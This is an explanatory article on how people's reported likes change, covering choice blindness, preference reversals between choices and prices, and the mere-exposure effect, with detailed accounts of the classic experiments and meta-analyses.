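# How repeated exposure and being told one's preferences change what people say they like

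## What does it mean to say that someone likes something?

Reported liking is how much a person says or shows they like a thing when asked, either by rating it or by choosing it over something else. It can change even when the person has learned nothing new about the thing, and psychologists have studied three ways this might happen. The first is repeated exposure, in which the person encounters the same thing many times. The second is availability, or how easily examples, reasons or options come to mind, which people use as a cue when they judge. The third is the told preference, in which the person is told, truly or falsely, what they like or chose.

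In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to mislead people about which face they had preferred. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter lays both pictures face down and slides one across the table. On a few trials, this is a hidden card showing the face the participant turned down. He picks it up, and the experimenter asks why he chose it. Some participants explained the choice by features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had just pointed at a blond woman might say he picked her for her dark hair. Psychologists use the term confabulation for sincere explanations like these, which give reasons that did not cause the choice.

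### Four things that can change

It is hard to say what this man likes, because "likes" can refer to at least four things: the feeling he has when he looks at a face, the choice he made when he pointed, the report he gives when asked, and his belief about which face he picked. The card trick acts on that belief. It can't alter the original choice, which he has already made. His report may then change to match the belief, and his feeling and his next choice may or may not change too.

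All four can also diverge outside the card trick. In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, yet were more likely to trade it away once they got it. People who failed to get an expected reward also chose a similar item more often but judged it less favourably. Researchers describe this as a split between wanting and liking. *Wanting, liking, and preference construction* reports a similar split for faces, whose pull on a viewer can differ from how likable the viewer finds them.

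What people say they like can also change while their liking stays the same. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a survey result from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz. Asked what matters most for children to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% of people answering in their own words said anything similar. The list probably reminded people of an answer they would otherwise not have thought of, or would have thought too obvious to write down, rather than making them value independent thinking more.

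Researchers can measure beliefs about the past with a simple memory test. In *From change blindness to choice blindness*, participants often remembered a swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but that the shift had disappeared a week later and, in a second experiment, within 15 minutes. A rating taken right after a choice may therefore reflect a preference that would be gone the next day.

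### Ratings, choices and prices

Researchers cannot observe a feeling directly, so they ask people for a rating, a pairwise choice, or a price. A rating is a number on a scale, usually given for one item at a time. A pairwise choice shows which of two items a person prefers, but not by how much. Statistical formulas such as the Bradley–Terry model can turn many such choices into scores. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give for an item, and its counterpart is the lowest price at which they would sell it.

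If all three measures drew on the same underlying preference, they would put items in the same order. Decision theorists call this requirement procedure invariance. Slovic points out in *The Construction of Preference* that physical measurement satisfies it. For example, two objects rank in the same order by weight whether someone sets them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighs each separately on a sliding scale. Choosing resembles using the pan balance, and rating or pricing resembles using the sliding scale, but with preferences the two methods often produce different orders.

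Different ways of asking people what they like can give different answers, partly because each draws attention to different features. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, proposed that features that are easy to compare, such as price, weigh more when people compare brands directly, while features that are meaningful but hard to compare, such as brand name, weigh more when people judge each brand alone. Erica Okada found that people tend to rate a pleasurable item above a useful one when they see each separately, but tend to choose the useful one when they see both together. She attributes this to the need to justify having fun. O'Donnell, Evers and colleagues (2019), in *Preference Reversals in Willingness to Pay and Choice*, compared choice with willingness to pay and found that choice favoured pleasurable goods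 while willingness to pay favoured useful ones. Whether choice favours pleasure therefore depends on what it is compared with.

The measures also differ in how much they respond to context. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* argues that choices should shift more than willingness to pay when the context changes, because asking for a price makes people think of what similar goods cost in shops, which is information from outside the experiment. An experimenter who measured only willingness to pay could therefore miss a change that choices would have shown.

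### Preference reversal

The classic demonstration uses gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- The P bet (P for probability): a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- The dollar bet: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

Their expected values (the average results over many plays) are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, with no real money at stake. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and, for each, named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play it.

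The students chose the P bet about half the time. Yet 127 of the 173 (73%) later asked more money for the dollar bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. This is a preference reversal, a change in how someone ranks two options, caused by a change in the method of asking. Indifference does not explain the reversals, because the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later reversed.

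Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that pricing has an obvious starting point, while choosing does not. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. This hardly affects the P bet, where a price just under $4 is about right, but it greatly inflates the price of the dollar bet, where the starting point is $16 and the expected value is $3.94. On average, the students priced dollar bets $3.56 above expected value and P bets 7 cents below it.

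A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account well. People's choices depended on the size of the possible losses but not the winnings, while their bids depended on the winnings but not the losses. These participants gave buying prices and did not overbid for dollar bets, which made the predicted reversals less common. The price people put on a bet therefore depends partly on whether they are buying or selling it. In later work that Slovic describes, experimenters replaced the money prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, so that the prize and the price were no longer both in dollars. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

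People reversed their preferences even when they had good reason to try. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel after long individual instructions, and saw every bet three times with reminders of their earlier answers. Six of them reversed in every pair where a reversal was possible, and five more did so sometimes. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, one such student had chosen the P bet over the dollar bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the P bet and 550 for the dollar bet. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

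Such answers can cost money. His answers imply that he should be willing to buy the dollar bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. Economists call this a money pump. Of the 11 students the experimenters interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change their original answers and insisted that these reflected how they felt.

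### Are preferences found or made?

The natural defence of stable preferences is noise: each person has one true order, and each answer reports it with some random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, and let errors strike choices at one rate and prices at another. There are four possible outcomes, and in the first experiment they occurred in these proportions:

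| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the dollar bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | *a* = 0.085 | *b* = 0.425 |
| Chose the dollar bet | *c* = 0.031 | *d* = 0.459 |

Writing out the probability of each outcome and combining them makes both error rates cancel, which leaves

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits the data. Even at one half, where the model fits best, noise should produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, but the observed rates were 42.5% and 3.1%.

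That rules out purely random error as the whole explanation, but people could still have stable preferences, because the errors might be systematic and might go away with practice. The economist Charles Plott argued for this view. In 1979, he and David Grether had run experiments meant to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They used better incentives and checked for many possible artefacts, but to their surprise the reversals persisted. In 1996, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott set out what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but an unfamiliar task can bias behaviour, and people need enough incentive and experience before their choices reflect what they want. On this view, as Braga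 and Starmer (2005) explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, the reversals are errors in what people state, and standard theory still holds. People may also have to discover their own tastes. *Preference Discovery* separates this from learning facts about goods, which is a sensible distinction, since a person can know all the facts about a fruit and still have to taste it to find out whether they like it.

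Slovic thinks that on many questions people have no preference until somebody asks for one. He borrows a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A constructed preference is like the third umpire's call, because a person forms it when asked, from whatever the question makes prominent. In the gambling experiments, asking for a price makes the winnings prominent and asking for a choice does not, so the same person constructs two different rankings, neither of which is the true one.

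Giving people experience with the choices should help decide between these views, but the results are mixed. Slovic notes that two groups of economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This supports Plott, but less than it might seem to, because people penalized for inconsistency could be discovering their preferences or constructing more consistent ones. Around 2000, Sugden and his colleagues ran tests in which people repeated the tasks for money, and violations of standard theory often persisted.

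Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work with Tversky helped found behavioural economics, had a different objection to the hypothesis. He said it treats rational choice as needing no explanation and uses psychology only to explain mistakes, like a theory of vision that explained only illusions. But he still thought some answers were better than others. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he argued that people often recognise one of their conflicting answers as closer to their "true self", usually the one they gave when they were calm and had time to think. He also argued that people are dumbfounded by some questions. Sugden doubted that people's judgements about their true selves are that stable.

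The claim that preferences are constructed is also narrower than it sounds. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments. Johansson, Hall and Chater, who doubt that preferences are fixed, still accept that no experimenter will talk people out of preferring cake to death. A reasonable position is that preferences range from firm to nearly absent, and that where a given preference lies has to be determined case by case. The two views make different predictions about what happens when someone tries to influence a preference. If the person already has a stable preference, the influence adds an error to what they report, and the error should fade as they gain experience. If they don't, they use the influence in constructing a preference, and the result may well last.

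### How big is a change?

Experimenters use different scales, so they convert their results into effect sizes. The most common is *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Another is *r*, the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, the number of people who chose the P bet had a very strong correlation with the difference in possible losses between the two bets (0.82) and almost none with the ratio of the possible winnings (−0.03).

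The face experiment can serve as a worked example. Johansson and colleagues used two sets of face pairs, and the faces within each pair were more alike in one set than in the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, average similarity was 5.7 in the more similar set (standard deviation 2.1) and 3.4 in the less similar set (standard deviation 2.0). The difference is 2.3 and the typical standard deviation is about 2.05, so *d* is 2.3 / 2.05, or about 1.1. For two groups of equal size, *r* is *d* divided by the square root of (*d*² + 4), or about 0.49 here.

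That is a big effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a score drawn at random from the higher group will be higher than one from the lower group about 79 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With a *d* of 0.2, the figure is about 56 in 100. An effect of that size can be real and still be of very little use for predicting what any one person will like.

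## Does seeing something repeatedly make people like it more?

In 1876, Gustav Fechner did the earliest known research on whether people come to like familiar things more. In 1910, another psychologist, Edward Titchener, described a "glow of warmth" that people feel in the presence of something familiar. Robert Zajonc, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed the modern claim that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve someone's attitude towards a thing. He made it in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965), a technical report that he published as a journal monograph in 1968.

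The mere-exposure effect is the rise in liking that comes from perceiving something repeatedly. "Mere" means that nothing else of consequence happens, so the person gets no reward or new information. Earlier research had not isolated exposure in this way. Studies of contact between racial groups had mixed it with cooperation and long acquaintance, and advertisers nearly always show a product next to something attractive. If liking rises in such cases, exposure may have had little to do with it.

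Zajonc offered four kinds of evidence, two from correlations and two from experiments:

| | How favourable a word's meaning seems | How much people like a thing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations | Favourable words are more common in print | People prefer countries, cities and flowers whose names are common in print |
| Experiments | Repetition improves the guessed meaning of nonsense words and Chinese characters | Repetition raises liking for photographs of men |

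### Common words and common vegetables

Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. He then looked up how often each word occurred in the Thorndike–Lorge count, which covered about 4.5 million words of print from the late 1920s and early 1930s. The favoured word was also the more common one in 126 of the 154 pairs. "Happiness", for example, occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. The students mostly agreed even about words that don't obviously praise anything. For instance, 97 of the 100 chose "on" over "off", and "on" is about eight times as common.

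The pattern held for things as well as for words. High-school students ranked ten countries by how much they liked them, and the ranking correlated at 0.89 with how often the countries' names appeared in print. The correlation was 0.85 for vegetables and 0.89 for flowers. For seven of the vegetables, Zajonc also compared the students' ratings with the tonnage that American farms produced in 1963 and found a correlation of 0.96.

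As Zajonc recognised, none of this shows that exposure causes liking. Farmers may grow a lot of corn because Americans like corn, and people may write more often about things they like. Another problem with the word counts is that English seems to have more bad words than good ones. Prefixes such as "un-" and "in-" mostly attach to favourable words and make them unfavourable. When students sorted a large sample of adjectives for Zajonc's colleague Warren Norman, they put about 2.3 times as many in the "bad" pile as in the "good" pile. In Zajonc's list, the favoured words were on average 2.3 times as frequent as their opposites. Because these ratios cancel out, people might write about good and bad things equally often but use more different words for the bad ones.

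People's liking for the look of each letter of the alphabet had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the letter appears in English. Letters don't become common because people like their shape, so liking can't be the cause of frequency in this case, but a third factor could still cause both. Ruling that out requires an experiment in which the researcher controls who sees what, and how often.

### Nonsense words, Chinese characters and yearbook photographs

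Johnson, Thomson and Frincke ran the first experiment of this kind in 1960. Their participants rated nonsense words on a scale from good to bad, pronounced each word one, two, five or ten times, and then rated the words again. Ratings improved for words pronounced at least twice but fell slightly for words pronounced once. However, every participant pronounced "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once, so the result could have depended on the particular words rather than the number of repetitions.

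Zajonc rotated 12 words through six frequencies (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 exposures), so that across participants every word appeared at every frequency. Participants pronounced the words during training and rated them only at the end. Zajonc told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each word's meaning was. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them five or more times than from people who had seen them two or fewer times.

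Saying a word aloud involves more than perceiving it, so in the next experiment Zajonc replaced the words with Chinese characters. The participants knew no Chinese, so they could not pronounce the characters even silently. They looked at each one for about two seconds. Eleven of the 12 characters showed the effect.

These two experiments are weaker evidence about liking than they look, because participants guessed at meanings and never said how much they liked anything. In Zajonc's own word counts, common words tended to mean good things, so a person could sensibly guess that a word that keeps turning up probably means something good, without feeling any warmer towards it. Zajonc granted that people's assumptions about words could influence their answers, more so for nonsense words than for Chinese characters, and he turned to faces partly for that reason.

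In the third experiment, University of Michigan students looked at yearbook photographs of graduating men from another university, shown at the same frequencies as before. The students believed they were in a study of visual memory. They then rated how much they might like each man as a person. Ratings rose with exposure overall, and a result this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but only nine of the 12 faces showed the effect. This was the least consistent result of the three experiments, even though the students were asked most directly about liking.

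Some evidence does not depend on what people say. In one experiment, researchers played one of two tones to fertile chicken eggs. After hatching, each group of chicks chose the tone it had heard in the egg. Chicks can't guess what the experimenter hopes to find, but approaching a sound is not quite the same as liking it.

### A curve that flattens

In Zajonc's experiments, ratings rose in a straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of the number of exposures. The first few exposures therefore did most of the work. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, fitted their later results in the same way, with a line of the form

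liking = *a* + *b* log(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of exposures, *a* is how much people like something they have never seen, and *b* is how steeply liking rises. Adding 1 to *n* allows for things seen zero times, since zero has no logarithm. If the formula holds, the rise from 0 to 25 exposures builds up like this:

| Exposures | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 5 | 55% |
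| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 100% |

The formula also implies that exposure should do almost nothing for things people already know well. Going from 1,000 exposures to 1,010 should raise liking by about 1/240 as much as the first ten exposures do. When Amster and Glasman repeated ordinary English words to their participants, the words' ratings did not change. Zajonc replied that people have already met such words thousands of times, so ten more encounters should make no visible difference. His reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Mere exposure mainly makes new things acceptable, and it gives little reason to expect long-held tastes to change.

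### How big is the effect?

Most of what psychologists know about the size of the effect comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In the first, published in 1989, Robert Bornstein found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking across 208 experiments. That is a *d* of about 0.54, so a more familiar item would be rated higher than a less familiar one about 65 times in 100. In the second, published in 2017, Matthew Montoya and colleagues estimated how liking changes as exposures accumulate and typically found an inverted U, in which liking rises at first and later falls.

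| | Bornstein | Montoya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 208 experiments, 1968–1987 | 268 curves from 81 articles |
| Main result | Average correlation of 0.26 | Inverted U |
| Type of stimulus | Weaker for drawings and paintings | Inverted U for everything visual, but not for sounds |
| Length of each exposure | Strongest when brief | Inverted U below 10 seconds and above 1 minute |
| Timing of the rating | Stronger after a delay | Inverted U when people rated after seeing everything |
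| Series that repeat a single item | No significant effect | Inverted U |

Bornstein also found that the effect was weaker in children, and weaker when people could easily recognise what they had seen before. Psychologists have argued at length about the recognition result because it bears on whether people need to be aware of an exposure for it to increase their liking.

The two analyses agree more than the table might suggest. Bornstein also found that liking usually peaks within 10 to 20 exposures and that it then declines in some studies. The analyses differ on series that repeat a single item. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) emphasize Bornstein's finding that exposure had no significant effect in these series but a moderate effect in mixed series. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U in both kinds of series.

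The inverted U also needs some care. Analysts detect it by fitting a curve of the form

liking = *a* + *bx* − *cx*²,

where *x* measures exposure and *b* and *c* are positive. This curve peaks at *x* = *b*/2*c* and then falls. But a curve that only flattens out, like Zajonc's, will also give a positive *c* if *x* is the plain number of exposures. So a positive *c* does not prove that liking ever drops. For that, the peak has to lie within the range of exposures that people actually received.

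### Attempts that found nothing

Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, lists five published failures to find the effect and suspects that more went unpublished because journals have tended to prefer positive results. If so, the true average is lower than the published 0.26.

The most thorough study that failed to find the effect is *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults* (Chow, Rhodes and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hoped that older people moving into a care home would settle more easily if they had already seen photographs of the staff and residents many times. To check that the effect works at all ages, they ran four online experiments with 379 people, about half of them aged 18 to 35 and half 65 or over.

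Participants first saw 24 faces with neutral expressions and pressed a key to say whether each was male or female, which kept them paying attention. In three of the experiments, each face appeared three, five or seven times, for 0.1, 0.5 or 1 second depending on the experiment. In the fourth, faces appeared once or three times. After a questionnaire that took five to ten minutes, participants rated those 24 faces and 24 new ones from 1 to 5 for how much they would like the person.

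Repetition made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, so Chow and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured "no effect of repetition" over "some effect" by 79 to 1, 48 to 1, 33 to 1 and 16 to 1. For the younger adults alone, the evidence was weaker in one experiment, at 1.8 to 1. The ratings were sensitive enough to detect other differences. In the first experiment, for example, younger faces averaged 3.09 and older faces 2.86.

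The small number of exposures probably doesn't fully explain the result, since by Zajonc's formula seven exposures should produce nearly two thirds of the rise in liking that 25 would. The online setting may have contributed, although people tend to do about as well on such tasks online as in the laboratory. The use of faces is a more plausible explanation. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to call one stranger more likable than another for no good reason. Young (2022) points out in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* that they would probably not feel this reluctance about a song. Faces also gave the least consistent results of Zajonc's three sets of stimuli. In addition, most of Chow and colleagues' participants noticed the repetition, which on Bornstein's evidence should have weakened the effect.

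Chow and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses or analyses, so their study does not settle the question. But they expected to find the effect, and they tested roughly 95 people per experiment, compared with between 10 and 27 in the four earlier studies of age and mere exposure. They also mention the possibility of a decline effect, in which a finding shrinks or vanishes as later researchers test it on more varied people. Mixed results from recent experiments with other stimuli would fit this explanation. One team failed to find the effect in one of four experiments, and Mrkva and Van Boven failed to find it in one of five. A real effect of moderate size would also produce roughly this pattern, because some experiments would miss it by chance.

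### More often than what?

In the usual experiment, each participant sees some items many times and others only a few times. If someone likes the face they saw 25 times, it could be because they saw it that many times or because they saw it more often than the other faces in the session.

Mrkva and Van Boven tried to pull the two apart. They began by collecting ratings from older experiments in which people saw some Chinese characters exactly nine times, on a scale from −3 (dislike) to 3 (like). The ratings depended heavily on what else was in the slideshow:

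| How often other characters appeared | Liking for characters shown nine times |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.77 |
| 81 times | 0.20 |
| 243 times | −0.02 |

These numbers come from different experiments with different participants, so other things could have differed too. Mrkva and Van Boven then ran their own experiment, varying absolute and relative exposure separately. People who had seen an item nine times liked it more when the other items had appeared less often, and less when the others had appeared more often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. Mrkva and Van Boven conclude that much of the mere-exposure effect comes from items standing out against their surroundings.

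This fits Bornstein's finding on series with a single item, where there are no other items to stand out against, but it is hard to reconcile with Montoya and colleagues' finding. It also has to account for an experiment that Zajonc and two colleagues published in 2000, in which repeated exposure raised liking for the repeated items and for similar ones that people had never seen. If exposure can raise liking for a whole category, its effect isn't only a matter of ranking items within a set. Both processes probably operate, with relative exposure mattering more in the slideshow experiments that dominate the literature.

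An accidental result from 1974 also shows the effect of context. Zajonc and colleagues had shown American students 86 slides of Chinese men and then, to let them practise with the rating scales, a photograph of a white American student. Nobody had seen him before, and people rated him as no more familiar than a face they had seen once or twice. Yet they liked him better than any of the Chinese men, whom they had seen up to 25 times. In an earlier study, where the same photograph appeared among those of 11 other American students, its liking score was a point lower. The researchers suggested contrast, relief from boredom and the participants' prejudices as explanations. Whatever the combination of causes, people can easily prefer something new to familiar things that have become tedious.

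### Boredom and attention

Zajonc at first doubted that liking would eventually fall with repeated exposure. He pointed out that his word counts ranged from a handful of occurrences to more than 75,000 and showed no sign that people prefer moderately common words. But this evidence was correlational, and he had already admitted that correlations could not establish the effect of exposure. In 1953, Richard Alpert had played people sounds with unfamiliar rhythms. They disliked the sounds at first, came to like them, and then grew indifferent as the repetitions continued. In 1972, Zajonc and three colleagues found that liking for abstract paintings did not keep rising with exposure.

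How closely people attend to the thing also seems to matter. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner varied this in three experiments with music. When people heard the music only incidentally, they liked pieces more the more often they had heard them, and this pattern was stronger for stimuli that resembled real music. When people listened closely, their liking for the most realistic pieces rose and then fell, but the fall was weaker or absent for less realistic stimuli. Close attention to real music therefore seems to bring on boredom. This result qualifies Montoya and colleagues' finding that liking for sounds does not follow an inverted U, since for some sounds it does under the right conditions.

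Paying more attention to something can also make people like it more. In one of Kirby's experiments, 352 students watched eight letters appear one at a time, nine times each. They had to keep four of the letters in mind and respond according to whether each letter was one of the four. Afterwards, they were shown pairs containing one memorised letter and one other letter, and chose the more attractive of the two. They favoured the memorised letters, with a *d* of 0.34, even though they had seen both sets equally often. With abstract images in place of letters, the *d* was 0.91. A second measure of liking, based on how quickly people sort items together with pleasant words, gave even larger differences. The key press does not explain the preference, because it made no difference whether students pressed a key for the memorised letters, as they did in half of the letter experiment, or for the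 others.

In *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search*, Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins (2019) describe the effect as robust after incidental exposure but unclear when people are also judging whether they remember an item. Kirby's results suggest that what people do with an item during exposure can matter as much as how many times they see it. Incidental listening may have helped in Szpunar and colleagues' experiments mostly by delaying boredom, which is less likely when people see a letter briefly nine times.

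### Things people dislike from the start

Two experiments from the early 1970s suggested that repeated exposure does not make unpleasant things more likable. Perlman and Oskamp showed people photographs of men in favourable or unfavourable settings, for example the same man dressed as a priest or as a prisoner. People liked the unfavourable photographs less the more often they saw them. Brickman and colleagues found something similar for abstract paintings that people disliked at first sight. Both declines were small; one was not statistically significant, and the other was only marginally so.

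Zajonc and colleagues thought that these experiments had mixed up disliking something at the outset with having the dislike reinforced at every exposure. To separate the two, they showed 96 women photographs of 12 Chinese men, up to 25 times each. They told half of the women that the men were distinguished scholars and scientists, and the other half that they were serious criminals. Within each half, some women heard nothing more, while the others heard a field or crime, such as "botany" or "arson", every time a face appeared.

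In the formula *a* + *b* log(*n* + 1), a bad introduction lowered *a* and left *b* about the same. The women liked the supposed criminals less at first, but their liking rose with exposure about as fast as it did for the scholars. The rise disappeared only when a crime accompanied every appearance. In that group, ratings of how good and how honest the men were fell with exposure, ratings of liking stayed roughly flat, and ratings of how handsome they were still rose. In a second experiment, with 96 other women, neutral letters of the alphabet replaced the crimes and fields, and ratings of the supposed criminals rose with exposure in every condition.

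General discomfort does not seem to prevent the effect either. In 1973, Johnson seated people on uncomfortable stools in closed cubicles that smelled of formaldehyde and were at 90°F, and up to 50 exposures under these conditions did not reduce liking. Saegert, Swap and Zajonc found that same year that people liked one another more after repeated encounters, whether the circumstances were pleasant or unpleasant.

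Zajonc and colleagues concluded from this that the effect is robust, but they limited the claim to things that people dislike only moderately. An opinion formed from one sentence on a tape is probably shallower than the dislike people feel when they see an ugly picture. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues reported that people liked poor paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. Mrkva and Van Boven list this among several findings that exposure increases liking less for negative things than for neutral or positive ones.

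Bad paintings may be a special case, because people can notice something new when they look at a painting again. Someone who sees a clumsy picture for the tenth time may have found faults they missed at first. Their opinion has then changed because they learned more about the picture, which by definition is not an effect of mere exposure. The same applies to good paintings that people come to admire. Viewers have much less to discover in a Chinese character they can't read, which is one reason experimenters use such dull materials.

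### Outside the laboratory

In ordinary life, people who see something repeatedly usually also learn about it. In 1967 a student at Oregon State University began attending a class inside a large black bag, as part of an exercise by his teacher, Charles Goetzinger. The other students were hostile at first, then curious, and eventually friendly. The story is a standard illustration of mere exposure, but there was no comparison class, and the students were also learning week by week that the person in the bag meant them no harm.

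Early studies of music and paintings have a similar problem. Zajonc observed that the experimenter was usually the class's own teacher, who had often made his own tastes known, and that students often answered aloud where the others could hear them. Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to their students once a week for 25 weeks, and liking rose for the classical records but not for the jazz. Downey and Knapp played a varied programme to 33 students once a week for five weeks, and liking rose for every piece except the patriotic song "Columbia, the Gem of the Ocean". In 1937 Abraham Maslow projected 15 paintings by great masters on four successive days. Six days later, his participants preferred them to 15 unfamiliar works by the same artists. After many sessions in the same room, he also asked whether anyone wanted to change seats, and nobody did.

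Advertising offers better-controlled evidence. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007) had students read an article on a computer while banner advertisements flashed above it. The students later rated the banner shown most often above those shown less often or not at all. Stafford and Grimes (2012) tested the effect in a real lecture course by placing brand logos in a corner of the slides. Kirby counts their study among those in which liking rose, while Mrkva and Van Boven cite it as a sign that the effect may be smaller or absent when people are unaware of what they have seen. Liking is harder to raise for established brands, as the logarithmic curve would predict. Among companies, heavier media coverage has been associated with a worse reputation, even where the coverage was mostly favourable.

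Most of these studies measured ratings, but Becknell, Wilson and Baird tested choices in 1963. They showed women slides of nonsense syllables one, four, seven or ten times, mixed in with landscapes and advertisements. They then offered the women pairs of boxes of nylon stockings, with the syllables printed on them as brand names, and asked which brand they preferred. The women tended to pick the brand whose name they had seen more often. Zajonc considered this more convincing than the classroom studies, though he warned that people may also read a better meaning into a name they have seen often. A shopper might also assume that a name she has seen before belongs to an established brand, which is often true in real shops.

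## Why would familiarity turn into liking?

A shopper may reason that a familiar brand is probably an established one, but reasoning presumably doesn't explain why chicks approach a tone they heard in the egg. Psychologists have therefore looked for simpler explanations of the mere-exposure effect. Repetition may remove something unpleasant, such as wariness of a new thing or uncertainty about it. It may also make the thing easier to perceive, so that people either enjoy the ease or mistake it for liking. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity and art, proposed that people also get bored, which would explain why liking can fall again.

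### Liking without recognition

Until about 1980, most theorists assumed that people come to like a thing by getting to know it. Someone who hears a piece of music several times, for example, learns to recognise its patterns and anticipate what comes next, and enjoys this. If that were right, repeated exposure to a thing shouldn't make people like it more unless they learn something about it. *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980) tested this assumption by making the exposures so poor that people couldn't later recognise what they had seen.

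Researchers showed 24 people ten irregular black octagons, five times each, in dim flashes lasting one millisecond. They warned participants that the images would not really be visible, but asked them to watch closely and acknowledge each flash. Participants then saw ten pairs of octagons for one second each, with one octagon from the flashes and one new one in every pair. They said which one they liked better and which one they thought they had seen before. Half made all the liking judgements first, and the other half started with all the recognition judgements.

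Participants identified the octagon they had seen before 48% of the time, about what guessing would produce, but they liked it better than the new one 60% of the time. Of the 24 participants, 16 preferred the old octagon in more than five of ten pairs, and five correctly identified it in more than five. Someone answering at random has about a 38% chance of picking the old octagon in more than five pairs, so luck alone should produce about nine such people. Participants who were sure which octagon they had seen were right only 45% of the time.

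Zajonc took results like these as evidence that feeling and recognition depend on partly separate systems, so that people can like something before they know what it is. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the preference itself. With 240 judgements, a score of 48% is compatible with a true recognition rate as high as 54%, so some memory may have survived. People were also more confident about liking than about recognition, averaging 2.29 and 1.60 on a scale from 1 (guess) to 3 (sure). Someone who expects to fail a memory test may disregard a vague impression that they would still use to say which shape they like, so the same faint memory could affect liking and leave recognition at chance.

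Several teams repeated the basic result in the 1980s. Elliott and Dolan repeated it in 1998 while scanning people's brains, and found that preference judgements activated different areas from recognition judgements. This fits Zajonc's idea of separate systems, although any two questions might activate different areas. Two papers from 2013 reached different conclusions about awareness. *Exposure is not enough* reported that hiding images from awareness can abolish the effect, while *The mere exposure effect is modulated by selective attention but not visual awareness* reported that the effect depends on whether people attend to the images. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc had asked participants to pay close attention, so their result does not show that exposure works on people who are looking elsewhere.

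### Wariness that fades

Zajonc proposed that animals and people are slightly afraid of anything new. *Cardiovascular change during encoding predicts the nonconscious mere exposure effect* (2014) describes his explanation in four steps: a person meets something unfamiliar, reacts with reflexive fear, meets it several more times without harm, and feels better as the fear fades. In *Mere Exposure* (2001), Zajonc described this as a form of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog comes to associate a bell with food. Here, the person comes to associate the unfamiliar thing with the absence of harm, which serves as the reward.

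On this account, exposure should increase liking even when people don't recognize what they have seen, because a reflex does not depend on conscious memory. It should not increase liking when something bad accompanies each exposure. Zajonc's 1974 experiment found roughly this: liking stopped rising if participants heard about a crime every time they saw a man's face. Johnson's experiment in hot, foul-smelling cubicles is harder to explain, because the discomfort should have spoiled the reward but did not reduce liking.

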